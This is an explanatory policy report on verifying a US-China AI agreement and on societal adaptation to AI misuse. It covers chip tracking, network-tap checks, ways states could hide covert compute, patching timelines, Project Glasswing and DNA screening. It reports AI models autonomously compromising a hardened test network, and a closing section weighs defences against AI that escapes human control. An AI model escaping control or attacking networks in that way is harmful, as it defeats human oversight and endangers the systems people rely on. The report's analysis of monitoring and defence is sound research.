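Manufacturers and cloud companies already know who bought most AI chips. The AI Futures Project would combine their records with a search of large data centres, which Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours hold about 99% of the compute useful for advancing AI. The project's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips relies on this concentration. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of ten methods, also suggests using customs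 and bank records, since a burst of chip imports into a region with no declared data centre would be suspicious. One precedent it draws on is Blue Lantern, a programme in which American officials check the buyers of US arms before and after delivery.

Chip smuggling provides a real-world test of how well outsiders can find chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations had found evidence of nearly 300,000. If the median is right, there was no public evidence of more than half of the smuggled compute. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments together worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy only a few hundred H100s.

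These investigators could not enter Chinese data centres, so governments that cooperated should do much better. But 98.5% is a demanding target in a country where so many chips arrived illegally. If the Chinese government wanted to comply, it might have to offer an amnesty for smuggled chips. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to hide them from Beijing as well as Washington.

New chips are easier to count than old ones. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at a chip factory could likewise count finished chips without learning how anyone makes or uses them.

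Satellites can help find sites missing from the records. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial images show details smaller than a metre, enough to pick out cooling equipment, and that infrared cameras can detect waste heat. Power data helps show a site's size. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so a hidden cluster of 100,000 would draw about 140 megawatts, but one of 1,000 might use no more than a large office building. A state could also build the cluster underground, or put it inside a power plant so that its consumption doesn't show up on the grid, and pump the heat into a river. The AI Futures Project imagined a covert site beneath a hydroelectric power station.

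### Asking the people who know

A hidden project needs engineers, builders and guards, any of whom may reveal it. Intelligence agencies already recruit such people and intercept communications, and they don't need a treaty to do so. Baker and colleagues count intelligence as one of six "layers" of verification, largely independent methods that could each reveal a violation if the others failed. But intelligence is awkward to use as evidence, because a government may lose its source if it explains how it found a secret data centre, and may convince nobody if it doesn't.

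Inspectors can count the chips in a building, read training records and question staff. They could start fairly soon, since inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty began less than seven months after its signing. But Kokotajlo warns against relying on auditors who come once a month, because staff would know they had a month until the next visit. Auditors could also fail to recognise that a project presented as alignment research was training a more capable model. He prefers the AI 2040 proposal's public activity logs, which rivals could check in real time but which would reveal most of a company's training methods.

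Whistleblower programmes need a protected way to report violations and an incentive to do so, but no new technology. Wasil and colleagues cite the American programme for securities fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million in awards. An engineer in a secret military laboratory would be in much greater danger than a banker, and the state could cut off the engineer's contact with the outside. Regular in-person interviews would help, because they would give every employee a chance to speak without having to ask for one.

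The more people a secret project involves, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each insider had a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting the project in any given year, a project of 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of exposure within the year, and a project of 100 about 10%. A state can therefore lower this risk by keeping a project small, but a small team also makes slower progress. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective whistleblowing would be, because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. They are also unsure about interviews, which depend on whether accomplices can lie without being caught.

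### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors need instruments to find out whether a known data centre is secretly training a model. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, while an analogue sensor records a physical quantity such as power use. Chips training a model together have to keep exchanging large updates, whereas chips serving customers mostly receive and send text, images or video.

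*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from 2026, uses taps to tell training from everyday use. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how the owner could keep its secrets:

1. The taps record the data, and the owner stores the recordings.
2. The inspecting country receives only a signed hash of each recording, a short code that would no longer match if the owner altered it.
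3. The inspectors later pick some recordings at random.
4. A sealed-off set of computers repeats the work in those recordings and gives the inspectors an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

Inspectors can check very few recordings because a training run takes so many steps. If they check a fraction $f$ and the owner has falsified $n$, the chance of catching at least one is

$1-(1-f)^n$

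If inspectors check one recording in 1,000, they have a 10% chance of catching an owner who falsified 100 of them and a 99% chance of catching one who falsified 5,000. The fourth step is the riskiest for the owner, because the computers that repeat the work have to handle the owner's models and its customers' data. Even a small amount of information extracted from those computers might reveal a valuable algorithm to the inspecting country.

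The AI Futures Project also suggests the cruder method of removing the fast network that joins the racks of chips and limiting the speed of the one that remains. At 10 megabytes per second, a full update for a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day to send, though the chips could still run the model for customers. Developers have found ways to train with much less communication, so this would probably slow training rather than prevent it.

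Hardly any of this equipment is ready. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether manufacturers can make enough taps that keep up with the traffic, and whether splitting an optical signal would leave it too weak. Cankaya wants pilots, beginning with a data centre that inspectors have restricted to serving customers. Another idea is to wipe the chips' memory regularly so that nobody can build up progress on a hidden training run. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, a provable wipe of one rack apparently took about 24 hours and missed more than 100 terabytes.

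Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects its monitoring technology to take one to two years. If the median time until dangerous AI is two years, the technology has a 50–71% chance of being ready in time. Harack and colleagues' estimate of a "few years" would lower the chance further. Baker and colleagues give no date, but expect that cheaters could get around such devices until engineers have done much more work on them. Cost is a smaller problem. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that the later cost would be perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

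Features built into the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence. Some chips can already confirm at start-up that their software is genuine, or keep data encrypted while they process it. Baker and colleagues describe how similar features could make a chip log its own work for later analysis. But a country that designs or manufactures chips could hide a back door in them, and owners might have to replace chips that are too insecure to verify. Some of these features could also let an outsider switch chips off, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

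### What a hidden 1.5% could do

Suppose these methods work as well as the AI Futures Project hopes, and a covert project gets all of the remaining 1.5% of compute. The group calculates that it would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. The catch-up formula gives a much shorter time. With 1/67 of the compute, the project would match what the whole could do at the start after

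$t = \frac{\ln 67}{\ln g}$

which is 3.8 years if algorithmic efficiency triples annually and 2.3 years if it grows sixfold. Getting ten years out of the formula requires $g$ to fall to about 1.5.

The agreement is supposed to lower $g$ by holding back new algorithms everywhere. A commenter on *AI 2040* guesses that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which a covert project would not have. If 90% of the progress were removed (on a logarithmic scale), a yearly gain of 6 would fall to 1.2, and the catch-up time would rise to 23 years. If only half were removed, the gain would be about 2.4 and the catch-up time only 4.7 years. So the decade depends heavily on how well the governments restrict research, which is what they can check least well.

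The formula also measures only how long it takes to match the starting point. The covert project would still have to produce the explosion, with few researchers and little compute for experiments. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, ten times as much compute makes an explosion about five times as fast, so an explosion with 1.5% of the compute would take about 19 times as long.

| Length of the explosion with all the compute | With 1.5% of it |
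|---|---|
| 1 year | 19 years |
| 3 months | 4.7 years |
| 1 month | 19 months |

A decade is therefore plausible if the explosion would otherwise take at least about six months. Kokotajlo accepts this connection and argues that anyone who fears a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big open projects to get there within months, and should be even more alarmed by the present race. This is a good argument for an agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement could last ten years.

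Detection helps more the longer the project has to hide, so slowing the project also makes it more likely to be discovered. If the other side has a 15% chance of discovering it each year, the project has a 69% chance of staying hidden for the 2.3 years that the formula gives for $g = 6$, but only a 20% chance of staying hidden for ten.

These numbers are far from certain. The estimate, held with 80% confidence, is that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving a competent American government unambiguous evidence. The team also reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects. It is not always clear what the 1.5% is a share of, since Astral Codex Ten also applies it to China's own chips. If China had 8% of the world's compute and hid 1.5% of that, the project would have 0.12%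 of the world total and would need 6.1 years at $g = 3$.

The start date may matter more than any of this. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. If governments waited until AI systems were doing most of the research, a covert project could take copies of those systems and use them from the first day.

### Where checks fail

Someone might use very little compute to discover a far more efficient algorithm, so inspectors who watch data centres would not notice. Only interviews, informants and spies could reveal it, and a researcher working at home may have no colleagues to report it. Any agreement that restricts research as well as chips would therefore rely on the least certain evidence to check one of its most important rules.

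Dispersed hardware is a smaller worry, at least for now. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run on scattered machines was about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used specialised AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would take 5–10% of the world's phones and personal computers to train a single frontier model, which nobody could organise in secret. A government could more plausibly divide a project among a dozen ordinary-looking data centres, so Harack and colleagues want verification to cover small sites as well as large ones.

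Because a state controls its own territory, it has many other ways to cheat. It can delay inspectors, intimidate witnesses, or put the chips on a military base and refuse entry on grounds of national security. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. But armed forces will have real secrets in their data centres, so an honest government might refuse too. An agreement could require military AI to use separate, smaller sites, or allow only the automated checks in military data centres once those checks are ready.

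Even perfect monitoring would show only that a country was obeying a rule, such as a limit on training compute. Baker and colleagues point out that whether the rule makes AI safe enough is a separate question.

### The record in arms control

Inspectors have been much better at verifying the destruction of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones. By July 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet international investigators held it responsible for a 2017 sarin attack.

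Nuclear inspectors have also missed secret programmes. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site and found nothing wrong, while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme partly at the same site. The full extent of that programme came out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Syria worked on a secret reactor for roughly six years before Israel bombed it in 2007, and foreign intelligence found it, not inspectors. The agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites after the Iraq case, so inspectors may be more capable now than the older failures suggest.

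Compliance with an AI agreement would be easier to check than compliance with a nuclear one in some ways and harder in others. A covert AI project needs chips that only a few factories can make, whereas many countries can mine uranium. But nuclear work leaves physical traces. In 1992, inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Inspectors couldn't tell from a chip whether it had trained a forbidden model last month unless somebody had recorded its work at the time. Detection might also need to be faster. Syria's reactor took six years to expose, which would be too long if a hidden AI project could catch up in 2.3 or 3.8 years.

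### What could be checked within six months

If the United States and China made an agreement in the first half of 2027, they would have to begin without most of the monitoring equipment. They could still check a good deal:

- Each government declares its large data centres and the number of chips in each, and the other compares the totals with manufacturers' sales records.
- Inspectors visit the biggest sites, count the racks, and seal any chips that the agreement requires to stay off. A meter on the power supply shows if someone turns them on again.
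- Other inspectors at the chip factories count new chips and follow them to declared sites.
- Staff at data centres and AI companies get a protected way to report violations, and inspectors interview some of them regularly.
- Both countries use satellites and intelligence to look for anything undeclared.

This would be enough to check a rule that certain chips stay off or that nobody builds another large data centre, but not a limit on training inside a data centre that still serves customers, because power readings do not reliably distinguish training from serving. As a stopgap, technicians could remove the fast network between racks, which an inspector can confirm by looking. People could go on using existing models, though some companies would have to rewrite software, and a determined developer could probably still train models slowly.

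Much of the preparation can start before an agreement exists. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Officials could begin by agreeing on how to count different kinds of chips and then hold a trial inspection at one data centre in each country.

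## Protecting society once many actors have the capability

Inspections and chip controls can delay the spread of dangerous AI, but it needs ever smaller computing clusters, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Another strategy is to use that delay to strengthen software, hospitals and disease monitoring while only a few developers have a dangerous capability, so that it does less damage once many actors have it. This work doesn't require an agreement between the United States and China, and companies, local governments and volunteer programmers can each do part of it.

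### Adaptation instead of lasting non-proliferation

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued for this strategy in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was answering Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who combined deterrence between great powers with a plan to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Under that plan, governments and companies would track advanced chips, guard model weights and build in safeguards against misuse. Toner agrees that AI could soon help terrorists hack power grids or release new pathogens, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. But she doubts that governments can prevent such attacks indefinitely by restricting access.

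A government can monitor the most advanced AI by watching a few developers. But restrictions on a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, would have to cover more and more people as that capability became cheaper. Toner imagines a world in which bomb-makers needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, even real nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, although uranium was a physical bottleneck.

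Toner would instead make the most of the adaptation buffer. She supports limited delays in the spread of new capabilities to lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts so that defenders can start earlier. When she presses people who call for non-proliferation, many turn out to want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already identified where such defences could act. They compare the problem to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They trace a harmful use of AI from the attempt to its consequences and look for ways to avoid the attempt, defend against it, or remedy the damage. The cyber examples in the table are theirs, and the biological ones apply their framework to measures that Toner and public-health planners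 discuss.

| | Aim | Attack on a power grid | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make the attempt harder or riskier | Detect intruders and prosecute them across borders | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend | Keep the attempt from succeeding | Find and patch software flaws | Protective equipment, vaccines |
| Remedy | Limit the damage afterwards | Backup power, drills for restarting the grid | Treatments, spare hospital capacity |

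### When the buffer is long enough

The buffer $B$ is the lag $\ell$ between the leading models and widely available ones, plus any warning $w$ that defenders get before the first dangerous model appears. If they notice the danger late, $w$ is negative. A defence will be ready in time if

$B = \ell + w > t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{build}} + t_{\text{deploy}}$

where the three times on the right are those needed to find the weakness, build the defence and put it into use.

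AISI estimates that the lag for cyberattacks is four to seven months, or about 120 to 210 days. Suppose defenders get no forecast but notice the capability at once, so that $w$ is zero. Developers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by the model Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Organisations then have to install the patch, and the median time for full patching rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's report on Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Building and deploying the patch therefore takes about 57 days, which leaves 63 to 153 days for finding the flaw.

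A typical flaw at a typical organisation therefore fits inside the buffer, but attackers look for the exceptions. Verizon found that organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack. The security company Qualys supplied some of the data, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine separately. By that measure, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after the government listed the flaw, and about 9% stayed open in the long run. If the cases were independent, a network with ten of them would have a 61% chance of at least one staying open in the long run. Qualys sells tools for faster patching, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but the figures draw on more than a billion records.

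The number of flaws also matters. If developers can fix $c$ flaws a month, clearing a backlog of $N$ takes $N/c$ months. At 100 fixes a month, a backlog of 1,000 takes ten months, longer than the whole buffer. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Setting priorities helps a great deal, because only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 had reached the government's list. That share could rise as AI makes the rest easier to exploit.

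Once a patch is released, defenders must also install it before attackers can compare the old and new code, find the flaw and exploit it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google has found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. Against such an attacker, an organisation that takes 43 days to patch could be exposed for most of that time. In November, the US government gave federal agencies three days to fix a flaw in OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. Canonical, which maintains the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. This saves time, but the patches can introduce new flaws.

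Some defences work whether or not a patch arrives in time. Organisations can require a second proof of identity at login, keep detailed logs, and have staff watch for intruders. A test published on 1 December indicates that much may depend on such staff. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both took control of their target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

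AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further caveats, including a router error that gave the models an unintended shortcut. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI could evade a capable security team. Defenders may still have little time to prepare. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. The lag could be longer if followers find this jump harder to copy.

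### Early access for defenders

Developers can make better use of the buffer by giving defenders the strongest cyber models first. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

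In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They joined eight weeks after the first group, a delay that would use up nearly half of a four-month buffer. The same month, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

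The partners found far more flaws than anyone could quickly fix. Mozilla repaired 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, but by late May developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Many of these projects rely on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

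By October, Anthropic was claiming at least 129,000 verified flaws from the partners' work between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck criticizes the results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public ledger, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained about 1,500 findings a week but only two fixes. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws.

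The ledger understates the programme's usefulness. It apparently leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products, and Anthropic has said that the ledger misses some patches released without an announcement. Garrity also notes that attackers have exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concludes that the company exaggerated the danger. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had repaired the worst flaws first, so the low number can't settle whether Garrity is right. The ledger's 1,670 duplicates are more worrying, because if other researchers keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers probably can too.

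Other critics are concerned about the organisations left out. HaystackID, a data-services company, says in a newsletter that these organisations face the new threat without the new tool. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such access, but the programme had only about 200 participating organisations after its June expansion. The programme also benefits people outside those organisations, because one repair to a common program can protect millions of users, but it does not help a hospital whose software is so old that nobody maintains it.

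Anthropic responded in October with three levels of access for vetted security professionals. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, its Claude Opus 5.5 model refused all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users at the lowest level of vetted access. At the next level, intended for people who attack networks with the owner's permission, it refused none and completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. Vetting therefore has to be reliable, because an impostor at that level would have access to the model's full hacking ability.

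### Biological defences take longer

Toner lists several measures against AI-assisted bioweapons: screening orders for synthetic DNA, better disease detection, broad vaccines and antivirals, and stocks of protective equipment. She says she is not an expert and offers the list as a sketch. Some of these measures have taken a long time in recent history.

| Defence | Time from decision to use | Ready within 4–7 months? |
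|---|---|---|
| Typical software patch | About two months once someone has found the flaw | Yes |
| Rule on screening DNA orders | 18 months in the US plan of 2023–25 | No |
| Vaccine against a new pathogen | 11 months to first approval, about two years to reach half the world | No |
| Protective equipment | Days or weeks from a stockpile, much longer if factories have to expand | Only if someone has already bought it |

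Companies that screen DNA orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In October 2023, President Biden ordered officials to set screening standards, and buyers with federal funding were due to comply from April 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the standards. Even the original 18 months from order to compliance would have been much longer than the buffer of roughly four to seven months that AISI measured for cyberattacks.

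Scientists usually can't design a vaccine for a new pathogen until they have seen it. Chinese researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut this interval to 100 days. With a buffer of 120 to 210 days, that would leave only 20 to 110 days to make and distribute billions of doses. The better use of the buffer is to build factories, plan trials and develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses.

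Governments can buy protective equipment before they know which pathogen they will face, but they often don't. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a full-blown pandemic. Reusable respirators last for years, so they are a sensible purchase even for a government that doubts short timelines.

The buffer for biology may already have run out. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which Toner took to mean that the buffer had begun. If open-weight models trailed by the six to ten months AISI measured for cyberattacks that year, they would have reached the same point between August and December 2025. But AISI says its results for cyberattacks do not carry over to other capabilities, and a novice with good advice still has to succeed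 in the laboratory. Nobody has a measured lag for biology that would settle the question.

### What one country can do alone

A government can stockpile masks, give hospitals backup power, rehearse restarting the grid and make its agencies install patches without other countries' agreement. It also benefits from paying programmers in other countries to repair open-source software that its citizens use. But a pathogen released elsewhere will cross its border, and attackers can use unpatched computers abroad to reach its networks.

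Screening DNA orders is especially weak if only some countries require it, because a buyer refused in one place can order from another. If four out of five companies screened their orders, a buyer who tried five at random would still have a 67% chance of finding one that didn't. If every country with such companies adopted the same rule, the buyer would find no company that skipped screening. Common standards should be enough here, since the companies already have skilled staff and screening costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. Manufacturers of machines that print DNA in the customer's laboratory would have to follow the standard too.

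Common standards also work fairly well for reporting software flaws. By convention, researchers give developers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and they do this across borders without a treaty. AI could make 90 days too long, but researchers and companies could agree on a shorter period among themselves.

Poorer countries need aid as well as standards. Signing up to a rule won't help a health ministry detect an outbreak sooner if it cannot afford laboratories, and a duty to notify others is useful only after someone has noticed the outbreak. The COVID-19 pandemic showed how little countries can count on help arranged during an emergency. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India restricted exports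 during its own outbreak. Regional factories and supply contracts signed beforehand would be more dependable. Aid could also improve computer security by paying for security staff and for replacing equipment that no longer receives updates.

American and Chinese members of a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University have examined whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by non-state actors. Export rules could hinder such coordination. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Defenders in other countries need these flaw-finding tools to check their own software.

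### The dispute over open-weight release

Open-weight models would give those defenders access that no foreign government or company could withdraw. AISI notes that users can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change. Running them privately matters to a bank or ministry that cannot send its code to an American company. Access to closed models is less dependable. According to a notice from Anthropic, the US government directed the company in 2026 to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bernardi and colleagues also count outside scrutiny and a wider spread of power among the benefits of open release.

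The argument against release is that it cannot be undone and that, as CAISI found, safeguards give little protection once people host a model themselves. If a model can help design a pathogen and no vaccine will be ready for a year, early release gives attackers most of that year to use the model.

In October, the Chinese company Moonshot tried a compromise by removing hacking-related material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the weights. By Moonshot's own measurements, which nobody has independently verified, the model scored 81.0% on a hacking test, lower than the 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions but still higher than its predecessor. Filtering therefore slowed the spread of the capability without stopping it, and someone with the weights could try to teach the model what Moonshot had left out.

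The other obvious compromise is to delay releasing the weights until defenders have used the closed version to prepare, which would add directly to $\ell$ in the inequality. This works only if other developers also hold back equally capable models. Delay also helps more against hacking than against biological threats, since two more months would let many organisations finish patching but wouldn't produce a vaccine. Fixed delays may therefore be less useful than deciding separately for each capability, based on whether the relevant defences are ready.

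### Defences against uncontrolled AI

Toner's argument is about people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control, because humanity has long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines smarter than people. Defenders can often use a stronger model to resist attackers who have a weaker one, but they lose that advantage if the strongest model is itself the attacker. A superintelligence might also find weaknesses that nobody had thought to look for, as OpenAI's models did on a small scale in AISI's simulated network.

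Others expect ordinary defences to help even here, at least against systems that are dangerous but not overwhelmingly capable. Amodei fears that AI agents could hijack computers across the internet, which is less likely if fewer computers have unfixed security flaws. An AI trying to make a pathogen would need DNA, equipment and probably human helpers, and screening could catch some of its orders. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a slower danger, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. They suggest limits on automation in high-stakes work, human approval for the most serious decisions, and ways to remove AI systems from roles where they do harm. These measures depend on people noticing the problem while they still have the power to act.

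The value of these defences may depend on how fast AI advances. In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh argues that a plan of this kind requires relatively long timelines, a gradual rise in capabilities, and defences that improve faster than attacks. Toner says she does not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and political turmoil. If AI research ran ten times as fast, about 19 months' worth of progress at the old pace would occur in the 57 days that organisations now need to build and install a patch. Defenders' AI would improve too, and could write the patch in minutes, but vaccine trials, new factories and replacement equipment for old hospitals would still take months or years.
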